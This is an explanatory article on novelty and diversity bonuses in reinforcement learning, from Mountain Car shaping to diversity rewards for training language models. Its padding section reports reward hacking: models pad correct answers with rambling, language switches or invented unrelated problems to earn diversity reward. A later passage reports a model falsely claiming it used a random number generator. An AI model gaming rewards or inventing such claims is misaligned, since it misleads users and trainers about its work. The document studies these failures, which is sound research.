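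In Mountain Car, a weak car has to get out of a valley by first driving up the opposite slope to gain speed. It loses 1 unit of reward per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. The researchers tried three extra rewards with PPO:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | Went further up the slopes early on, then learned to avoid the goal |
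| Potential equal to the current distance | Did not learn to avoid the goal, but learned no faster |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far | Reached the goal sooner and kept doing so |

The car learned to avoid the goal because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the extra reward. The researchers gave this reward a weight of 4, so a car more than 0.25 units from the bottom earned more for its position than it lost for each step. The ordinary potential prevented this but penalised the car for rolling back, which it has to do to build up speed. The researchers instead used the greatest distance the car had reached so far, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back. They smoothed this measure so that a single lucky run up the slope would not use up the bonus at once.

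These experiments illustrate the theory well, but the tasks are small. None of them requires the agent to leave a steady reward to find a better one.

### Taking the bonus back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler way to fix an existing bonus. The method, PBIM, gives the agent its usual bonus until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that earns bonuses of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode loses 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 = 2.35 on the third. Discounted to the start, that loss is 1.9, which equals the discounted total of the two bonuses, 1 + 0.9.

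The bonus therefore adds nothing to the return of any complete episode. The set of optimal policies stays the same as long as episodes end and the bonus for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. The second condition holds for count bonuses, RND and prediction error, but generally not for empowerment.

Even when every policy gets the same total bonus, the bonus still leads the agent to explore, because the deduction comes long after the behaviour that earned the bonus and the agent takes time to learn about it. Until then, the agent explores as if it could keep the bonus. An agent that learns about the deduction too soon will stop exploring before it has solved the task.

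Because the deduction comes at the end, the agent may also learn to avoid the places where episodes end, which are often near the goal. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at every step, so the expected gain along the way and the expected loss at the end are both zero.

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM on a grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus for a position was a weight divided by the number of times the agent had visited it in that episode. The table shows how many million training steps the agent needed before it reliably reached the goal, and how many steps it then took to get there on average.

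| Bonus | Weight 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Weight 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95, 35.9 | never |
| Ordinary | 1.46, 37.3 | 6.07, 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29, 37.1 | never |
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67, 36.4 | 1.26, 51.2 |

With the larger weight, the ordinary bonus often changed which policy was best, and the agent trained with it took longer routes. The agent trained with normalised PBIM learned nearly five times as fast and found shorter routes. With the smaller weight, the PBIM agent learned slightly more slowly than the one with the ordinary bonus.

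They also tested the methods on a small grid with a cliff, where the agent needs no bonus. RND distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal. The agent with plain PBIM never reached it either. With normalised PBIM, the agent did as well as one with no bonus.

Long episodes are a problem because the deduction must grow to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of almost 23,000 on the last. Lidayan and colleagues also object that what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next, so a potential that measures knowledge shouldn't drop when the episode ends.

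### Changing the bonus only when it matters

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM with an RND bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long. PBIM never scored a point, though they ran each version only once. A related method, which takes each bonus back after a delay instead of at the end of the episode, worked best with a one-step delay but still did significantly worse than plain RND.

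Their own method, ADOPS, lets some actions earn more bonus than others, provided that the bonus doesn't change which actions are best for the task. The program keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. It corrects the bonus in two cases:

- If an action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
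- If an action is at least as good for the task, but a lack of bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two are level.

In an invented example, an agent in a given state takes actions A and B a quarter of the time each and C half of the time. Its expected task reward from that state is therefore 10 units and its expected bonus is 1.5, for a total of 11.5.

| Action | Task return | Bonus return | Correction | New total |
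|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | just over 1.5 less | just under 11.5 |
| B | 9 | 2 | none | 11 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 0.5 more | 11.5 |

Without the correction, the agent would prefer A, with a total of 13, although C is best for the task. Even with the correction, A earns more bonus than C, which could not happen with a potential-based bonus.

ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. The proof requires accurate value estimates and assumes that the agent won't settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would make that policy strictly better.

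An agent that is still exploring is unlikely to have accurate estimates. In the earlier example, the room gives 1 unit per step, γ = 0.9, and the door is unopened. The agent correctly estimates that staying is worth 10. If it assumes that the door leads to nothing better, it estimates that opening the door is worth 9, because doing so loses one step of reward. ADOPS would then remove enough of the bonus to keep the agent in the room, even though opening the door is actually worth 10.8. The correction favors the actions that the agent already estimates to be best, but exploration may be needed to correct those estimates.

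A variant called ADOPES avoids some of this by starting with the ordinary bonus and phasing in the correction as value estimates improve during training. ADOPES scored highest in *Montezuma's Revenge* and was the only version that Forbes and colleagues report as significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). This evidence is modest because it comes from a single game and they compared several methods.

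The same experiment included PIES, a method that reduces the bonus to zero during training. The agent then learns from task reward alone, so in principle the bonus can't change which policy is best. The bonus reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus ran out and never recovered, even though the agents spent the second half of training learning from task reward alone. This is evidence against the idea that a temporary bonus will leave good habits behind, at least in a game where task reward is so sparse.

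### Adjusting the weight of the bonus

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* presents EIPO, a method that changes the weight of the novelty bonus rather than its form. Ideally, the agent would maximise task reward and bonus together while still collecting as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows how much that is, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate.

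The exploring policy learns from (1 + α)r + b, where r is the task reward and b the bonus. With α = 0, both count equally, while with α = 3 task reward counts four times as much. The program updates α by the rule

new α = old α − step size × (task return of the exploring policy − task return of the other policy)

α rises when exploration reduces task reward, so the agent explores less, and falls when the exploring policy earns more task reward than the other policy, which gives the bonus more weight. The two policies take turns collecting experience. Each also learns from the experience the other collects, but this works only if they behave similarly.

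In a small test, the task reward was at the top of a map and randomly moving dots along the bottom kept earning the agent a bonus. The dots distracted RND agents, which did worse than agents without a bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first half-million steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after the agent found the task reward.

The researchers then ran EIPO on 61 Atari games. Averaged over the games, a run with EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of beating a run on task reward alone, compared with 49 per cent for RND at a single weight. On the games where RND helps, EIPO scored about as well as RND. It also beat RND on several games where RND's weight had been tuned for each game, which suggests that the right weight changes during training. In most games α rose over time, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training and the score jumped.

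There is no proof that EIPO's final policy is optimal. If the policy trained on task reward hasn't found a distant reward either, comparing the two can't reveal that anything is missing. If exploring means losing points for a long time, α will rise and may push the agent back toward task reward before it finds anything. EIPO also needs extra networks, and in preliminary tests its gains were less consistent when it used the prediction-error bonus than when it used RND.

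### Keeping the bonus out of the final policy

Another option is to leave the bonus unchanged but not apply it to the policy that does the task. Schäfer and colleagues' pairs of policies work this way, and First-Explore does too, though differently. The policy that does the task then has no incentive to seek novelty, but it learns from another policy's experience, which may include few examples of what its own choices would lead to.

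The comparison on Atari included a version of Schäfer and colleagues' method that kept the exploring policy close to the task policy. On the games where RND helps, this version's average score was only 1.5 times that of PPO without a bonus, while RND averaged 385 times and EIPO 436 times. A few games where PPO scores almost nothing probably account for most of the size of the two larger averages, and the margins of error are wide. Keeping the exploring policy close to a task policy that has found no reward may have prevented it from exploring far enough to find any.

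### Searching for a better reward

All these methods treat the task reward, with its discount factor, as the standard that the bonus must not change. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto instead separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward is then the one that gives agents the highest average fitness across a range of environments. As Lidayan and colleagues summarise it, that reward depends on what the environments have in common and on the agent's properties.

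For example, the agent with γ = 0.8 leaves the door shut. If fitness is the total reward over 100 steps, staying scores 100 and opening the door scores 99 × 1.2 = 118.8 on average, so a search over possible rewards would favour a one-time bonus large enough to make this agent open it. Adding a bonus would gain nothing for an agent with γ = 0.9 that already plans to use what it finds.

Such a search doesn't guarantee that the reward it finds will work in a particular environment, and a reward that works for one kind of agent may fail for another. The search also takes a lot of compute, because testing each candidate reward means training agents on it.

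A search could also look for a schedule that changes the bonus during training. In the Atari tests, a simple schedule that faded the bonus worked better than a constant bonus, although EIPO still had a 59 per cent chance of beating the faded version. The failure of PIES in *Montezuma's Revenge* shows the risk of fading the bonus too far. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how fast a reward can change without making learning unstable.

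### The limits of a harmless bonus

A potential-based bonus for the same door could use a potential of 0 before the agent opens it and 1 afterward. With γ = 0.8, opening the door earns an extra 0.8. The agent then loses (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2 on every later step, and these losses, discounted to the start, total 0.8 and cancel the bonus. Opening is still worth 4.8 and staying is still worth 5, so staying is still best. An ordinary one-time bonus of 0.8 would have raised the value of opening to 5.6.

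With γ = 0.9, opening the door was already the better choice, so a perfect planner would do it without the bonus. The bonus can help an agent that hasn't realised this, because it gives the agent an early incentive to try opening the door. The agent receives an extra 0.9 as soon as it does so and loses only 0.1 on each later step.

A bonus that preserves the best policy can help an agent find a patient strategy, but it can't make that strategy the best one unless it already is under the agent's task reward and discount factor. The caterpillar with γ = 0.95 should go to the bush, and the bonus might get it there sooner. If γ is below about 0.82, it should stay on its weed, with or without the bonus. A designer who still wants it to go to the bush has to raise γ, change the task reward, or use a bonus that changes the best policy.

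## What happens when language models are rewarded for novelty or creativity?

A language model is also a policy. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. When engineers train models to reason, the task reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model therefore has no small early reward to give up for a larger one later. Most novelty rewards for language models address a different problem. Training makes a model settle on one way of answering and stop trying others.

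### Scoring answers in groups

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO converts the reward r of each answer into an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the first token gets as much credit for the result as the last. A low discount factor therefore can't be stopping these models from exploring.

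GRPO takes no account of how an answer's method differs from the others. If six right answers use one method and a seventh uses another, training reinforces the common method six times and the rare one once, so the model can gradually stop using the rare one. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model to recommend a city to visit, then asked it 100 times. It recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times.

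Researchers measure this narrowing by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Suppose one model always solves five problems out of ten and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50 per cent. A second model solves each of the ten 40 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is lower, at 40 per cent, but its pass@8 is 98 per cent.

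To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers sample n answers, count the number c that are right, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If two answers out of 256 are right, the problem scores 0.8 per cent on pass@1 but 75 per cent on pass@128. Rare successes therefore count for a great deal when k is large.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO raised the pass@1 of a model with 14 billion parameters from 41.3 to 51.8 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but lowered its pass@128 from 73.8 to 71.6 per cent. The trained model was more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but the untrained model solved slightly more problems when given 128 attempts at each.

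A gain in pass@k shows that a model searches more widely, but not that it puts off reward within a task, because each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt and gets its own score. No attempt can use what an earlier one found, so doing worse on one attempt can't improve the next.

### Rewarding right answers that differ

The method that Li and colleagues introduced, DARLING, multiplies the quality of each answer by its diversity:

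reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

A trained classifier determines whether two answers differ in meaning or, in mathematics, in strategy. An answer's diversity is the fraction of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining jokes each differ from all three others, so each has a diversity of 1.

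In mathematics, a wrong answer has a quality of 0 and so gets no reward, however unusual it is. The next table gives the advantages for invented groups of eight answers, in which each wrong answer differs from all the others. DARLING subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Group | Common method | Rare method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five right by the common method, one right by the rare method, two wrong | 0.04 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
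| Seven right by the common method, one right by the rare method | −0.11 | 0.75 | – |
| Four right by each method | 0 | 0 | – |

In the second group, training makes the common method less likely even though it is correct. This continues until the two methods are about equally common. GRPO would learn nothing from that group because every answer has the same task reward.

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) avoids making right answers less likely. For each prompt, it stores numerical summaries of recent right answers. It gives a new right answer a bonus of 1 minus its similarity to the most similar answer, either stored or in the same group, and adds this bonus to the GRPO advantage. If all the answers in a group are right, one with a closest similarity of 0.9 has an advantage of 0.1, and one with 0.6 has 0.4. Training reinforces both, but it reinforces the more unusual one more strongly.

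*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, which gives correct answers a bonus for unusual wording or for formulas that no other answer in the group contains. An answer with five formulas, two of them unique, gets a formula score of 0.4. The bonus has an upper limit, and its weight shrinks during training.

The DIVER paper presents its diversity bonus as potential-based shaping and gives a proof that it leaves the best policies unchanged, but the proof doesn't seem to fit the method. The potential is the answer's diversity, and the extra rewards along an answer add up to its discounted diversity at the end. Grześ showed that when episodes can stop in different states, the potential has to be zero at the end. Here that would cancel the whole bonus, and since GRPO scores whole answers, nothing would be left to encourage diversity.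 DIVER works by changing the objective so that an unusual right answer is worth more than an ordinary one. If the designer cares only about correctness, this is harmless as long as wrong answers earn no bonus, but that is due to the restriction on wrong answers rather than the potential.

Another method compares answers with what the model would have written before training. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) keep a frozen copy of the model and reward correct answers whose reasoning is improbable under the copy. The standard of novelty then stays the same throughout training. The drawback is that an unusual style can keep earning the bonus after the model has adopted it, whereas a count bonus would fade.

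Curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), a 2025 method from Runpeng Dai and colleagues, computes its novelty reward from several critics, networks that estimate future reward. This novelty reward is closer to the disagreement bonuses used for game-playing agents than to rewards based on comparing texts.

### How much the bonuses help

The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved after reinforcement learning with and without a bonus. The tests differ between rows, so only the change within a row is informative.

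| Method | Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 23.4 → 26.9 | 53.4 → 61.0 (128 attempts) |
| DIVER | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks | 40.7 → 43.1 | – |
| ExTra | Qwen3-1.7B, six benchmarks | 47.1 → 52.0 | 66.4 → 73.2 (16 attempts) |
| Frozen copy | OLMo3-7B, OlymMATH-Hard | small gain | 29.0 → 36.0 (32 attempts) |

DARLING raised the 14-billion-parameter model's pass@128 by 10.2 points. Li and colleagues report a gain of 1.9 points in pass@1, but their scores for the individual benchmarks average to a gain of 3.9. The largest improvements were on HMMT, the hardest of the four benchmarks, where pass@128 rose from 34.4 to 50.4 per cent.

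Some of the most striking gains come from very few problems. DIVER's 6.7-point lead on the 2025 AIME competition, with 32 attempts, is two problems out of 30. ExTra's 20-point gain on the 2024 competition is six problems. The averages are more convincing. Several groups also found gains using different models and measures of diversity, so the gains are unlikely to all be due to chance.

Accuracy on a single attempt also improved, which is more surprising. One explanation is that a model that keeps using several methods during training has more chances to solve a hard problem and can then learn from that success. An experiment in the DIVER paper supports this by comparing a model trained on the more varied groups of GRPO answers with one trained on the less varied groups. With the more varied groups, the share of training problems that the model always solved was 1.1 points lower, but the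 share that it never solved was 3.1 points lower. Test scores were 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

The training procedure therefore makes the model slightly less reliable on easy problems but able to solve more hard ones. Like novelty search, it allows worse performance during the search to improve the final result. The model itself doesn't face this tradeoff when it answers a question.

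The weight of the bonus matters as much as it did for the agents in Hallway. ExTra's best weight was 1, with an average pass@1 of 52.0 per cent. At a weight of 5, pass@1 fell to 41.6 per cent and pass@16 to 60.9 per cent, both well below GRPO without a bonus. ExTra also includes a method for restarting from partial solutions, so novelty accounts for only part of its gain. With the bonus alone, ExTra reached 51.1 per cent on pass@1 and 70.6 per cent on pass@16.

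### Right answers with padding

How well a diversity reward works depends on how it measures difference. Averaging the distances between all pairs of answers can favour a few tight clusters. For example, if four answers are points spaced evenly on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.56. If two sit at each end, the average rises to 0.67, although the model now gives only two different answers.

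Chen and colleagues saw this in their city experiment, where a model rewarded for average distance recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times out of 100. Their own method, DQO, represents each answer as an arrow in a space of meanings and measures the volume that the arrows span. For two answers with similarity s, the squared volume is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. With more answers, any two identical ones reduce the volume to zero, so clusters no longer score well. The practical version adds a constant that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The model trained with DQO recommended 11 cities, although Budapest still made up 45 of its 100 recommendations.

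Language models have also learned to exploit diversity rewards in ways that make their answers worse. Li and colleagues tried replacing DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in only one answer in the group. Only right answers could earn this reward, but the model learned to increase it by adding text after the answer. It sometimes switched to another language or reflected on how hard the problem was. After solving a geometry problem about distances from walls, it wrote, "If I had to do it over, I'd probably number the walls or something."

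An invented example shows how rambling can increase the reward. Suppose a correct answer contains 100 four-word sequences, 10 of them unique, so its diversity is 0.1. Adding 300 unique sequences of rambling raises its diversity to 310/400, or 0.78. The answer checker still gives 1, because it checks only the final result. With this reward, the smaller model's average pass@1 was 22.5 per cent, slightly below the 23.4 per cent for GRPO without any diversity reward.

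Chen and colleagues' model learned a similar trick. For example, it correctly worked out that a woman had 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The model then invented problems that resembled the prompt. After working out how long a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it started a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

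The padding stopped when the researchers replaced the answer check with a reward model, a network that scores the quality of the whole response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DQO then had a higher pass@10 than GRPO (91.2 per cent against 87.9) and a slightly lower pass@1 (76.3 per cent against 76.8). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing a reward model limits the method, since much training on reasoning uses only answer checks.

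Rewarding wrong answers for diversity is even worse. The DIVER experiments tested a diversity bonus for right answers only, wrong answers only, and all answers. Whenever wrong answers could earn the bonus, responses became far longer and accuracy on the test problems fell sharply. A length penalty kept responses shorter, but accuracy remained poor. On a hard problem, writing something different is much easier than finding the solution, so the model learns to do that instead.

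Restricting the bonus to right answers was enough to prevent padding in those experiments, but not when Li and colleagues used the four-word count. DIVER also caps the bonus and shrinks its weight, which may have helped by limiting how much a model can gain from padding.

Open-ended tasks have no right answer to check. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method, MoDA, that first scores five responses from a frozen copy of the model to set a minimum quality for each prompt. Only responses above that minimum earn a diversity reward, which depends on the distance to the closest other response. MoDA also separately penalizes excessive length, language switching and faulty formatting, so its designers evidently did not trust the quality threshold alone to prevent padding.

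MoDA puts a numbered role in the model's prompt, such as role 3, and rewards each role for responding differently from the others. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original named about 18. Leaving out the role number is meant to restore ordinary behaviour, which is useful for questions with a single correct answer. Like Never Give Up's policy without a bonus, this option lets users get variety only when they want it.

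### Wrong answers that earn nothing

A bonus given only for right answers doesn't reward useful mistakes. A solution that finds the key idea but makes an arithmetic error earns the same as nonsense. In the example of the room with a door, the agent would get a bonus for opening the door only when it led to the better room. Nine times out of ten it would get nothing, even though it would have learned that the door led nowhere.

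The problem is greatest on hard tasks, where exploration matters most. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a task, a group of eight answers contains at least one right answer only about 8 per cent of the time. In the other 92 per cent or so of groups, the model receives neither a task reward nor a novelty bonus. First-Explore avoids this by rewarding an exploratory attempt for the success that follows it, even if the attempt itself goes badly.

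When every answer to a prompt is wrong, ExTra takes a partial solution from those answers and has the model continue from it in a later round, much as Go-Explore returns to a stored place before exploring. It chooses the partial solution with the lowest average uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions.

To test this choice, the researchers took 600 partial solutions to 22 problems and had the model complete each one 16 times. Lower uncertainty went with more successful completions, but the correlation was only −0.23. This was still the strongest correlation among the 21 measures they tried, several of which used the correct answer.

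Returning to the parts that the model was most confident about is nearly the opposite of seeking novelty. Doing this alone raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points. Combining it with the novelty bonus raised pass@16 from 70.6 to 73.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that seeking novelty produces a wider range of partial solutions to choose from.

### Creative writing

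Variety is part of what people want from creative writing, so a diversity reward is closer to the task. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary user prompts, with a reward model to judge quality. On EQ-Bench, where another language model compares pieces of creative writing, ordinary GRPO raised the model's rating from 636 to 659, while DARLING raised it to 905. A 70-billion-parameter model went from 737 to 1,261 with GRPO and to 1,531 with DARLING. DARLING did particularly well on originality and avoiding clichés.

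The same models also gave a wider range of responses to NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that allow many good replies. GRPO cut the smaller model's average number of distinct responses from 5.28 to 2.08, and DARLING raised it to 5.49.

In one of their examples of this variety, Li and colleagues asked the larger model for a number between 1 and 100. Before training, it always picked 53. Afterwards it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the four replies it attributed the number to an algorithm or a random number generator. A language model that only writes text has no such generator to call, so it almost certainly made the explanation up. If a reward favours new content and nothing checks the facts, a model can easily earn the reward by making things up.

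It is also unclear how well these tests measure creativity. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human judgements as the classifier that scores NoveltyBench, so a high score there partly reflects what training directly rewarded. EQ-Bench is more independent, but its judge is a language model and may favour the same qualities as the reward model used in training.

Chen and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human raters on 18 prompts. The raters found DQO's responses at least as varied as the ordinary model's on every prompt, and the judge's results mostly matched theirs. This is reassuring, but it concerns how much responses differ from each other, and ten very different metaphors for time may all be clichés.

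These rewards compare a response with others from the same model or with what an earlier version would have written, so they measure only how new the response is to the model. As with Schmidhuber's compression progress, a model can earn the full reward for something that human writers have used for centuries.

### Trying alternatives within one answer

The experiment with the frozen copy offers some evidence about exploration within a task. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a model on four kinds of logic puzzle, without any mathematics, then tested it on hard mathematics problems. The model first learned from another model's puzzle solutions, which raised its pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard from 16 to 23 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 29 per cent, and adding the novelty bonus raised it to 36 per cent, a difference of seven problems out of 100.

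The researchers also trained a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning as, for example, calculating, checking, proposing a tentative idea or abandoning an approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the model's longest unbroken run of calculating and checking from 3.2 to 6.6 passages on average. On mathematics problems, it reduced the number of tentative ideas per answer from 2.0 to 0.6 and the number of abandoned approaches from 0.41 to 0.08. The novelty bonus raised both rates back towards their earlier levels.

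On the training puzzles, these habits almost disappeared as the model solved more of them. That makes sense, because an agent that already knows a good approach has little to learn from trying others. But the model also explored less on unfamiliar mathematics, where alternatives might have been more useful. A model that judged the value of information well would have explored less on the puzzles and kept exploring on the harder problems.

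The model takes a small risk when it proposes an idea, because it spends tokens before knowing whether the idea will help. But those tokens reduce its reward only if the answer runs too long, and a half-finished solution to a mathematics problem earns nothing. The bonus made the model more willing to change its approach, but the model didn't have to give up an immediate reward to do so.

A stricter test would make the model give up some reward to get information. Suppose a coding agent can submit a program immediately, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or first run a test that reduces its reward by 0.1 and raises the chance to 80 per cent. If success is worth 1, testing first is better, with an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 compared with 0.6. None of the experiments with diversity rewards described above offers the model a choice like this. The DIVER paper leaves tasks with several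 rounds of interaction to future work. The evidence that language models learn to do worse at first and better later comes from LaMer and MAGE, which reward success over several attempts, not novelty.

A reward like DARLING's might even make the coding agent choose badly. Suppose the classifier distinguishes only between answers that use the test and answers that don't. If a share p of answers use it, those answers earn 0.7 × (1 − p) on average and the rest earn 0.6 × p. Training would settle at about p = 0.54, where the two are equal. If the test didn't raise the chance of success, the average task reward for using it would be only 0.5, but training would still settle with 45 per cent of answers using it. Task reward alone would favour always testing in the first case and never testing in the second, but the diversity reward keeps both choices in use in either case.
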